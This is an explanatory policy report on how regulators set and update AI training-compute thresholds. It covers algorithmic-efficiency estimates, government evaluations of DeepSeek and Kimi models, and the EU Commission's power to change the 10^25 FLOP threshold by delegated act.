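# How quickly regulators can update AI compute thresholds, and the legal procedures that allow it

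## What compute thresholds are and why they need updating

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can include decimals. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Several American and Korean rules use 10^26, ten times as much.

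A compute threshold starts to become outdated as soon as officials set it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and companies keep spending more on the largest models. A threshold that once separated a handful of unusual models from the rest can end up too high or too low. Someone then has to notice the problem, work out a new threshold and change the law.

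### Why legislators chose compute

Counting operations is simple. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. By the same arithmetic, about a thousand of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

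A developer can also estimate the total before training starts. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and 17 trillion tokens would put it over. Companies already make such estimates to reserve chips and find the money. Early estimates matter to regulators because a rule that protects a model against theft during training can only work if everyone knows beforehand that it applies, and they can't learn that by testing a model that doesn't exist yet.

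Heim and Koessler list further advantages. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Developers cannot easily escape the rules by using less compute, because with a given method that produces a weaker model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares most universities and small firms. They estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

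Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships between the two, called scaling laws. As training compute rises, together with data and parameters, a model makes fewer errors in predicting text it has not seen. Models that make fewer errors are generally better at practical tasks, though this relationship is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Small versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

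There is less agreement about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They reason that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and rarely more than 14%. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Events since 2024 favour this broader count, because compute has grown quickly for reasoning training, a later phase that teaches a model to work through problems step by step. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 paper by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, puts that growth at roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Such a gap cannot last long, but it is enough to turn reasoning training from a negligible share of total compute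 into a large one.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* surveys the European and American thresholds as of early 2026. The duties attached to these thresholds differ at least as much as the thresholds themselves.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. |
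| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties, with heavier ones for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million. |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties. |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Duties to identify, assess and reduce risks. |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies | 10^23 and 10^25 | Notice to the Treasury of certain investments above the lower number, and a ban on certain investments above the higher one. |

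The 10^26 threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. Neither the US government nor the EU explained in detail why it chose its threshold. Heim and Koessler interpret the US threshold as set just above the most advanced models of the time, and the EU threshold as meant to cover those models.

### Is compute too weak a proxy?

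Some researchers doubt that any FLOP threshold can identify the right models to regulate. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same case more briefly for policymakers. The company has an interest in where regulators set thresholds, but its arguments should still be judged on their merits.

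Hooker first points to small models that outperform larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are based on parameter counts rather than the number of operations used in training. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much training compute as a large model trained on little.

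A more serious problem is that companies can improve a model after training. They can let it work longer on each question, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or connect it to a search engine. These changes add little or nothing to the training compute total, yet Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

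Later evidence has strengthened this objection. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its o1 model, at a high setting, scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute on the reasoning training. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", creates a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training will miss most of the compute that produced its capabilities.

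Hooker's last main objection is that nobody can reliably forecast when dangerous abilities will appear, which is what officials need to know. Scaling laws forecast only how well a model predicts text. As a result, nobody can explain why the threshold should be 10^25 operations rather than half or double that. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute, but in Hooker's view such models did not clearly pose more risk than earlier ones.

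Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They argue that a threshold should still serve as a first filter, which identifies models for the regulator to examine and obliges their developers to test them. The test results, not the compute total, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU Act is close to this, since a developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

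Regulators also have a practical reason to use a filter. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that without one, a regulator would have to demand expensive tests of every new model. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them. Other filters have their own problems; the number of users, for instance, is known only after release.

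This reply works for a harmless model above the threshold, because the regulator can clear it after some paperwork and testing, but it works badly for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the tests that would expose the danger never take place. A law can provide another way to cover such a model. The EU's law allows designation, a decision that places one named model under the duties without changing the general threshold. Without such a provision, the filter depends on its number being right, so anyone who defends thresholds on these grounds needs somebody to keep the number current. Hooker also proposes a form of updating, in which the threshold adjusts automatically to catch the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures, much as the EU's poverty line moves with median income.

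### Down or up?

It is not obvious whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. The argument for lowering it is that algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that newer training methods need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that reaching some capability once took 10^25 FLOP and that a better method now does it with 2 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover new models with that capability unless the regulator lowered it to 2 × 10^24. These improvements are continual, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research on language models that equates them with a doubling of training budgets about every nine months.

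Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall, because the same capability can become less dangerous over time. Defenders get access to new models as well as attackers, and institutions adapt. If software companies use AI to fix flaws in their products faster than criminals can use it to find them, a model that looked alarming two years ago may not justify special duties today.

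Regulators chose cautious compute thresholds because they did not know what the largest models could do. The argument for raising a threshold is that once a few years of testing and use have shown that models of a certain size pose limited risks, there is little reason to keep watching all of them.

The number of models above a threshold also matters, because a regulator with a fixed staff can give each model less attention as the number grows. By Heim and Koessler's count, perhaps a handful of models available in the EU had crossed 10^25 FLOP by July 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before.

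A better training method gives regulators reasons both for and against lowering the threshold. It makes a model of a given size more capable, which argues for a lower threshold. But it also lets smaller companies and university groups build models that only the largest developers could build before, and a lower threshold would subject all of them to duties designed for those large developers. Cheaper chips, by contrast, bring more developers over the threshold without changing what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. A regulator may still raise the threshold to save work, but Heim and Koessler are right that doing so means accepting more risk.

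Much of this disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant for monitoring the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, should rise as those models advance. The EU Act is closer to the second aim, because it defines the capabilities that matter as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

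The threshold's purpose also affects how much harm a delay does. When a threshold is too high, developers have no duties for some models that should be covered, and may release one before the threshold is lowered. When it is too low, the harm is mostly unnecessary work for companies and officials. Fast procedures therefore matter most for lowering a threshold, especially after a sudden advance. Researchers disagree about how likely such an advance is. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, but still wanted the US government to re-examine its threshold at least every couple of months. Hooker points to changes in the basic design of models, such as the arrival of the transformer in 2017, and argues that another could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

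Changing a threshold's value will not always be enough. Epoch AI accepts that periodic updates could keep up if the only change were better pre-training algorithms. It doubts they can keep up with techniques such as reasoning training and distillation, whose effects on capability nobody can yet measure well. Regulators may instead need to count different operations or add another measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommends mechanisms for replacing the metric as well as the value. Replacing the metric is harder to do quickly because it means deciding again what the law should measure.

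### Who can change the number

How quickly a threshold can be updated depends largely on the kind of law that contains it. Primary legislation is law passed by a legislature, such as an Act of Parliament, a US statute or an EU regulation adopted by the Parliament and Council. Secondary legislation is binding rules that a government or agency makes under a power granted by primary legislation. If a threshold is in primary legislation and nobody else has the power to amend it, the legislature has to pass another law to change it.

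The EU's recent amendment of the AI Act gives an idea of how long that takes. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on 16 and 29 June 2026 respectively (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*). They entered into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after the proposal (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The AI Act itself took much longer, going from a first draft in 2021 to adoption in June 2024. The amendment also requires the Commission to settle certain exemptions for AI in regulated products through secondary legislation by 2 August 2027, more than a year after the amendment entered into force.

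Secondary legislation is usually faster because the legislature has already settled the principle and left only the detail to officials. The AI Act lets officials change its compute threshold this way. California's statute, by contrast, requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model but leaves any change to the legislature.

### The stages of an update

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to match the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model with a fifth of the compute. Before the law can respond, someone outside the laboratory has to notice, which may take a while if the company keeps the method secret and outsiders see only a model that performs better than expected. Experts then have to assess whether the claim is correct, whether the method works for other models, and whether the capabilities are ones the law is meant to cover. The evaluation delay is the time these two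 stages take, from the technical advance to an expert finding on which a regulator can act.

Officials then draft a new threshold and the reasons for it. They consult companies, researchers and the public, and in many legal systems must respond to the comments they receive. Legislators may then have a period to approve or block the change. Finally, the new threshold enters into force, either immediately or on a set date after publication. The procedural delay is the time from the expert finding to the new threshold's entry into force.

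Developers may still need time to comply after that. A company cannot complete a serious risk assessment within a day of learning that its model now falls under the law. This period adds to the time before anyone is safer, though it is not part of either delay.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that the US Congress could authorise interim final rules for compute thresholds. An agency would then put a new threshold into force before taking public comments.

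## How long experts take to assess an algorithmic advance

Even an agency that could change its threshold overnight would need evidence that the threshold was wrong. The example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, illustrates how quickly such evidence arrives. DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, which is V3 with added reasoning training, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the leading American models of the time on standard tests, and by outside estimates DeepSeek trained each with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

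### DeepSeek, from release to official evaluation

DeepSeek made the first step easy by publishing the numbers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In the technical report on the model, DeepSeek (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so the usual approximation gives

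6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a third of the EU threshold. Anyone with a calculator could have worked this out on the day the report appeared.

On 26 December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison was already sharing a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. V3 had taken 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which looked like the weaker model, had taken 30.8 million, eleven times as much. Chip hours are a poor measure of compute because chips differ in speed and in how much of the time they sit idle, but here the ratio is the same in FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times V3's total.

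After R1 came out, critics suggested that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) checked the claim against the reported chip time. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations during pre-training, so V3's total implies that they ran at about 23% of capacity. That is low, but chips training a mixture-of-experts model lose a lot of time exchanging data, and Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. An early comment in a LessWrong forum thread, *artemium's Shortform*, had assumed 40% of capacity, which would put the total at 5.6 × 10^24. Reasonable outside estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7, depending on whether they started from the model's size or its chip time. Both results here are well under 10^25, but for a model near that threshold, a difference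 this large would make it unclear whether the model had crossed it.

R1 was harder to assess because DeepSeek did not say how much compute the reasoning training had used. In this phase, the model writes many answers to each question and is trained to favor the approaches that produced the better ones. Epoch AI estimated the total from about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or 2.1 trillion tokens in all. It assumed 8 operations per active parameter and token, more than the usual 6 because V3's design needs extra arithmetic on long texts, which gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The numbers of questions and answers come from an earlier DeepSeek paper, so the estimate could easily be double the true figure. DeepSeek also ran a second round of this training. If that round used as much compute as the first, R1's total is about 4.5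 × 10^24 FLOP.

The US government published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI ran R1, its update R1-0528, the later V3.1 and four American models on 19 benchmarks. It did not test the original V3. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks, and the DeepSeek models were far easier to trick into following malicious instructions.

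CAISI's evaluation would not have helped anyone set a compute threshold, because training compute is not among its key findings. The American models in the comparison included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the comparison can't show whether R1 matched the most advanced models of January 2025. The 253 days also don't measure how long testing takes. CAISI was responding to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, so for most of that period it had no instruction to do the evaluation.

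### Testing a finished model

CAISI's later evaluations came much sooner. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* appeared on 12 December 2025, 36 days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 31 days after that model's release, and CAISI had finished testing after 22 days. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took only a week to assess Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July.

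The institutes worked that quickly by testing only cyber skills, with one benchmark of 41 tasks (developing attacks on a component of the Chrome browser) and one simulated break-in at a company network. K3 completed the break-in in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most capable models. Because K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, its margin of error was wider than for other models. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests once Moonshot had published the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it.

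Regulators would be unwise to save time by relying on a developer's own test results. DeepSeek's figures showed its V4 Pro model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

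Quick evaluations also need an institution that is working normally, because a government that wants an answer within a week has to keep staff, computers and private tests ready all year. The American institution may not be working normally. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it has no permanent director and has published none of its regular assessments since about August 2026, but HeadTopics is a news aggregator and so a weak source. The centre was still doing some public work on 24 November 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* asked for public comment on draft guidance.

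### From one model to a general rule

A test of one model shows what that model can do. To change a threshold, experts have to predict what other developers will be able to do with the same amount of compute, which requires understanding the method.

Experts first have to check that the gain is real. DeepSeek-V3 passes a simple check, since Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and does clearly worse on benchmarks. But some of V3's ability came from a model in the R1 series, whose reasoning skills DeepSeek transferred to V3 through distillation. V3's total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations does not include those used for this teacher model, so an expert who ignored the teacher would overstate how much of the gain came from better training methods.

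A method that works well in small experiments can also fail in large ones. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

An algorithmic advance can also save proportionally more compute on a harder target than on an easy one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers, the design on which today's language models are based, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers combined several smaller improvements, the total gain was less than 8-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted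 almost 22-fold. Multiplying published gains together is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a new model gains from them.

These experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and larger ones are slow. DeepSeek needed 3.7 days on 2,048 chips for each trillion tokens, or about 55 days for V3's pre-training. Repeating the run would show that the method works, but measuring the gain would require a second run with the older method. If the new method is three times as efficient, the older one needs three times the compute to match its performance, which would take more than five months on the same chips. A larger cluster would shorten this, but no regulator owns one. In practice, experts train a series of smaller models and extrapolate, with the uncertainty that Gundlach and colleagues found.

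The appropriate legal change depends on whether others can reproduce the gain. If only one company can use a method, a regulator can designate that company's model and leave the general threshold alone, but if everyone can use it, the threshold itself is wrong. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail, but outsiders know less about its training data, and better data may account for much of the industry's efficiency gains.

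Finally, experts have to separate the compute a developer spends on pre-training, on reasoning training, and on running the finished model, because each can affect performance. For example, DeepSeek reported a score of 59% for V3 on GPQA Diamond, and CAISI later measured 73% for R1 on GPQA. The two testers may have used different settings, but most of the difference is probably real. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training added between a fifth and two fifths to V3's training compute. R1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, which uses compute that no training threshold counts. To find out how much of the improvement comes from each, a tester would have to run R1 with its reasoning cut to various lengths.

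The assessment also depends on the comparison. V3 looks like a sudden leap next to Llama 3.1 405B, which used eleven times as much compute. But Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024, and guessed that the company was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. If that is right, the event that alarmed many people was ordinary progress that the American companies had not published. The evaluation delay also has no clear starting date, because one of V3's main innovations had been public since June 2024.

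### Estimates of the yearly gain

Even if experts cannot judge each new method quickly, they can estimate the average pace of improvement. The most often quoted figure, a threefold gain a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3 down to 1.8 times. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and the study covers only pre-training.

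Many of the same researchers' colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried again with newer models. Their difficulty was that benchmarks wear out, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

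where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they looked at families of Llama models whose members share a training recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed while b rises, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

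The weak point is k, which is estimated from only three model families, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their overall range runs from a factor of 1 a year, which means no progress, to a factor of 50.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. For a given level of capability, the paper identifies each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a line through those models. Repeating this for many levels with models from 2023 to 2025 gives a median gain of 16× per year, while an average using the author's own weights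 gives 60×. Both figures measure catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The author's forecast for the following year was 20×, lower than the weighted average, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Trend lines fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves fivefold a month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. One reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks.

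Much of the disagreement arises because these studies measure different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out reasoning training, MIRI's includes it, and the 2025 one excludes distilled models from its main calculation. The 2024 study also wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a critic's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The article's author still guesses that the true figure for all training compute is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but adds that the guess might change from one day to the next.

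There may not even be a single rate of algorithmic progress to measure. The 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain using small-scale experiments and published results. They argue that most of the rest exists only at large scale, and comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and concludes that the standard model of progress is misspecified. If this is right, a gain measured at 10^25 FLOP may be much smaller at 10^23, so small developers would catch up more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The same paper points out that the pattern could change. Researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs, and they might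 look for methods that favour small ones if compute became scarce.

Estimates of algorithmic progress published in 2026 still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments can keep control of advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February, lists three estimates that range from about 2.8 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still relies on the 2024 result, but also gives a figure of 3.2 times a year based on the falling price of running openly available models.

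A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger should follow the rate of catch-up progress, because another developer could reach that level with less compute than the threshold. The data on this rate are the weakest. A sensible working estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, provided officials remember that a threefold or eighteenfold fall would fit the evidence about as well.

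### How far a threshold drifts

Any of these rates can be turned into an estimate of the cost of delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the law takes t years to respond, then the threshold ends up too high by a factor of

g^t.

| Total delay | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02 | 1.035 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
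| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 15 months | 3.9 | 9.4 | 32 | 167 |

CAISI's evaluation came about eight months after R1's release, and the EU took about as long to make its recent amendment to the AI Act. One after the other, the two would have taken longer than the 15 months in the last row. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 after 15 months.

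In the top row, by contrast, a week's delay at a yearly rate of 6 times leaves the threshold only 3.5% too high. Nobody can measure training compute that precisely from outside, as the two estimates for V3 show. Cutting a procedure from fifteen months to three is well worth doing, because it reduces the error from a factor of 9.4 to 1.6. Cutting it from a month to a week removes only about another 12%, which is much less than the uncertainty about the yearly rate.

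Steady progress therefore calls for regular updates. If officials set a new threshold every six months and algorithms gained 6-fold in efficiency each year, the threshold would be off by at most a factor of about 2.4, not counting the time the update itself takes. They could cut the maximum error to a factor of about 1.6 by setting each threshold for the middle of the coming period, so that it starts slightly too low and ends slightly too high. Each update would need a fresh estimate of the average gain, but not a verdict on each new method. A standing group such as the EU's scientific panel could prepare that estimate on a schedule. If MIRI's highest figure is right, officials would have to update the threshold at least every three months.

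### When days matter

The formula assumes that progress is smooth. If one new method instead cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability to a tenth, the threshold would immediately be ten times too high. Steady progress at 6 times a year would take about 15 months to cause the same drift. Regulators cannot anticipate such a jump by scheduling regular updates.

Competitors who read about a new method still have to train a model with it, and a run like DeepSeek-V3's takes nearly two months. The company that invented the method may already have a finished model and could release it the same week the method is published. A regulator would then have days to deal with that company and perhaps weeks to deal with its competitors.

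Statistical monitoring will not detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress in time. Ho and colleagues simulated AI capabilities suddenly improving twice as fast, and measured how long their single capability scale took to detect the change. With realistic noise and all models speeding up, it took two to three months. Faster accelerations showed up only slightly sooner. In simulations without an acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. When they applied the method to real data, they found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, just short of the level they had set for an alarm.

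A regulator who needs evidence within days has to get it from the model itself. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can get a limited answer about one capability in a week, and the developer already knows how much compute it used. The test results and the compute figure together can show that a model below the threshold performs like models above it, but not whether the method works at other scales or for other developers. That may take months to learn, so a regulator who changes the threshold within days will be acting on incomplete evidence.

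## The European Union's power to change its threshold by delegated act

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act is secondary legislation that amends a non-essential part of a law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects. The Commission has held this power since August 2024. Some governments and experts were pressing it to revise the threshold by July 2025, but in December 2026 it was still 10^25.

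### What the Commission may change

Under the first paragraph of Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". Officials would ordinarily have to establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but the second paragraph sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which a model is presumed to have such capabilities.

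Under the third paragraph, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might make a change necessary, but does not specify whether to raise or lower the compute threshold in response. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it, and better hardware is mainly a reason to raise it.

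Under Article 51, the Commission decides when a change to the threshold is necessary, even though the article says it "shall" make necessary changes. The article sets no date for a review and does not require the Commission to explain why it has left the threshold unchanged. Someone could ask the EU's courts to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act, but they would have to prove that a new threshold was necessary, which is hard while experts disagree about whether it should go up or down.

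The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, but it is less clear that it could replace compute with a different measure. Some critics argue that reasoning training and distillation have made training compute a poor guide to capability. If they are right, a delegated act could add a second test alongside the compute threshold, though removing the compute threshold would probably require a new law.

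### The steps in Article 97

Article 97 of the EU AI Act (Chapter XI) sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state, following principles the EU institutions agreed in 2016. Article 97 sets no minimum length for this consultation, and the experts cannot veto the draft.

The Commission then normally publishes the draft online for four weeks so that anyone can comment. This is its general practice for delegated acts, but Article 97 does not require it, so the Commission could shorten the period in an emergency without changing the AI Act.

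Next, the Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object. They can block the act but cannot amend it, so if they want a different threshold, they must reject the act and wait for the Commission to adopt another. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs either a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither institution reaches its required majority, the new threshold takes effect.

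Parliament or the Council can extend the three-month objection period by another three months. The act can enter into force before the period ends only if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object.

Article 97 has no urgency procedure. Some other EU laws let a delegated act apply immediately and leave objections for afterwards, but a change to the compute threshold cannot take effect, even in an emergency, until Parliament and the Council have both consented or the objection period has ended. In 2026 legislators amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97 to give the Commission two unrelated powers but left the objection period unchanged.

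Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although any threshold the Commission had already set would stay in force. The power runs for five-year periods, the first of which began on 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power by about the start of November 2028. The power renews automatically at the end of each period unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months beforehand.

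### How long a change should take

The law sets no minimum time for changing the threshold. In theory, the Commission could consult national experts in a few days, skip public feedback and receive early consent from Parliament and the Council. Without early consent, the objection period takes three months. Four weeks of public feedback bring the total to about four months, or seven if either institution asks for more time. These totals exclude the time officials need to write the draft, answer comments and translate the act into the EU's 24 official languages.

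The table adds rough estimates for that work. Only the three-month and six-month objection periods come from Article 97.

| Stage | Hurried, with early consent | Ordinary | Ordinary, with an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consulting national experts | 2 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Public feedback | none | 1 month | 1 month |
| Revising, translating and adopting the act | 1 week | 1 month | 1 month |
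| Scrutiny by Parliament and the Council | 3 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 6 weeks | 8 months | 11 months |

Publication can add up to about three weeks, because an EU act enters into force 20 days after publication unless it names another date.

The hurried column applies only to a change that nobody opposes. Even then, Parliament's consent could take several weeks, because it meets in full session about once a month. Six weeks is a plausible best case, but a poor estimate if anybody opposes the change.

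If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when the Commission started work would be about 3.3 times too high after eight months and about five times too high after eleven. The Commission could reduce this error by setting the threshold for the date it expects the change to enter into force. Updates every six months would keep up reasonably well with steady progress, but they would be awkward under this procedure because officials would have to start on each new threshold before the previous one had taken effect.

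### The attempted revision of 2025 and 2026

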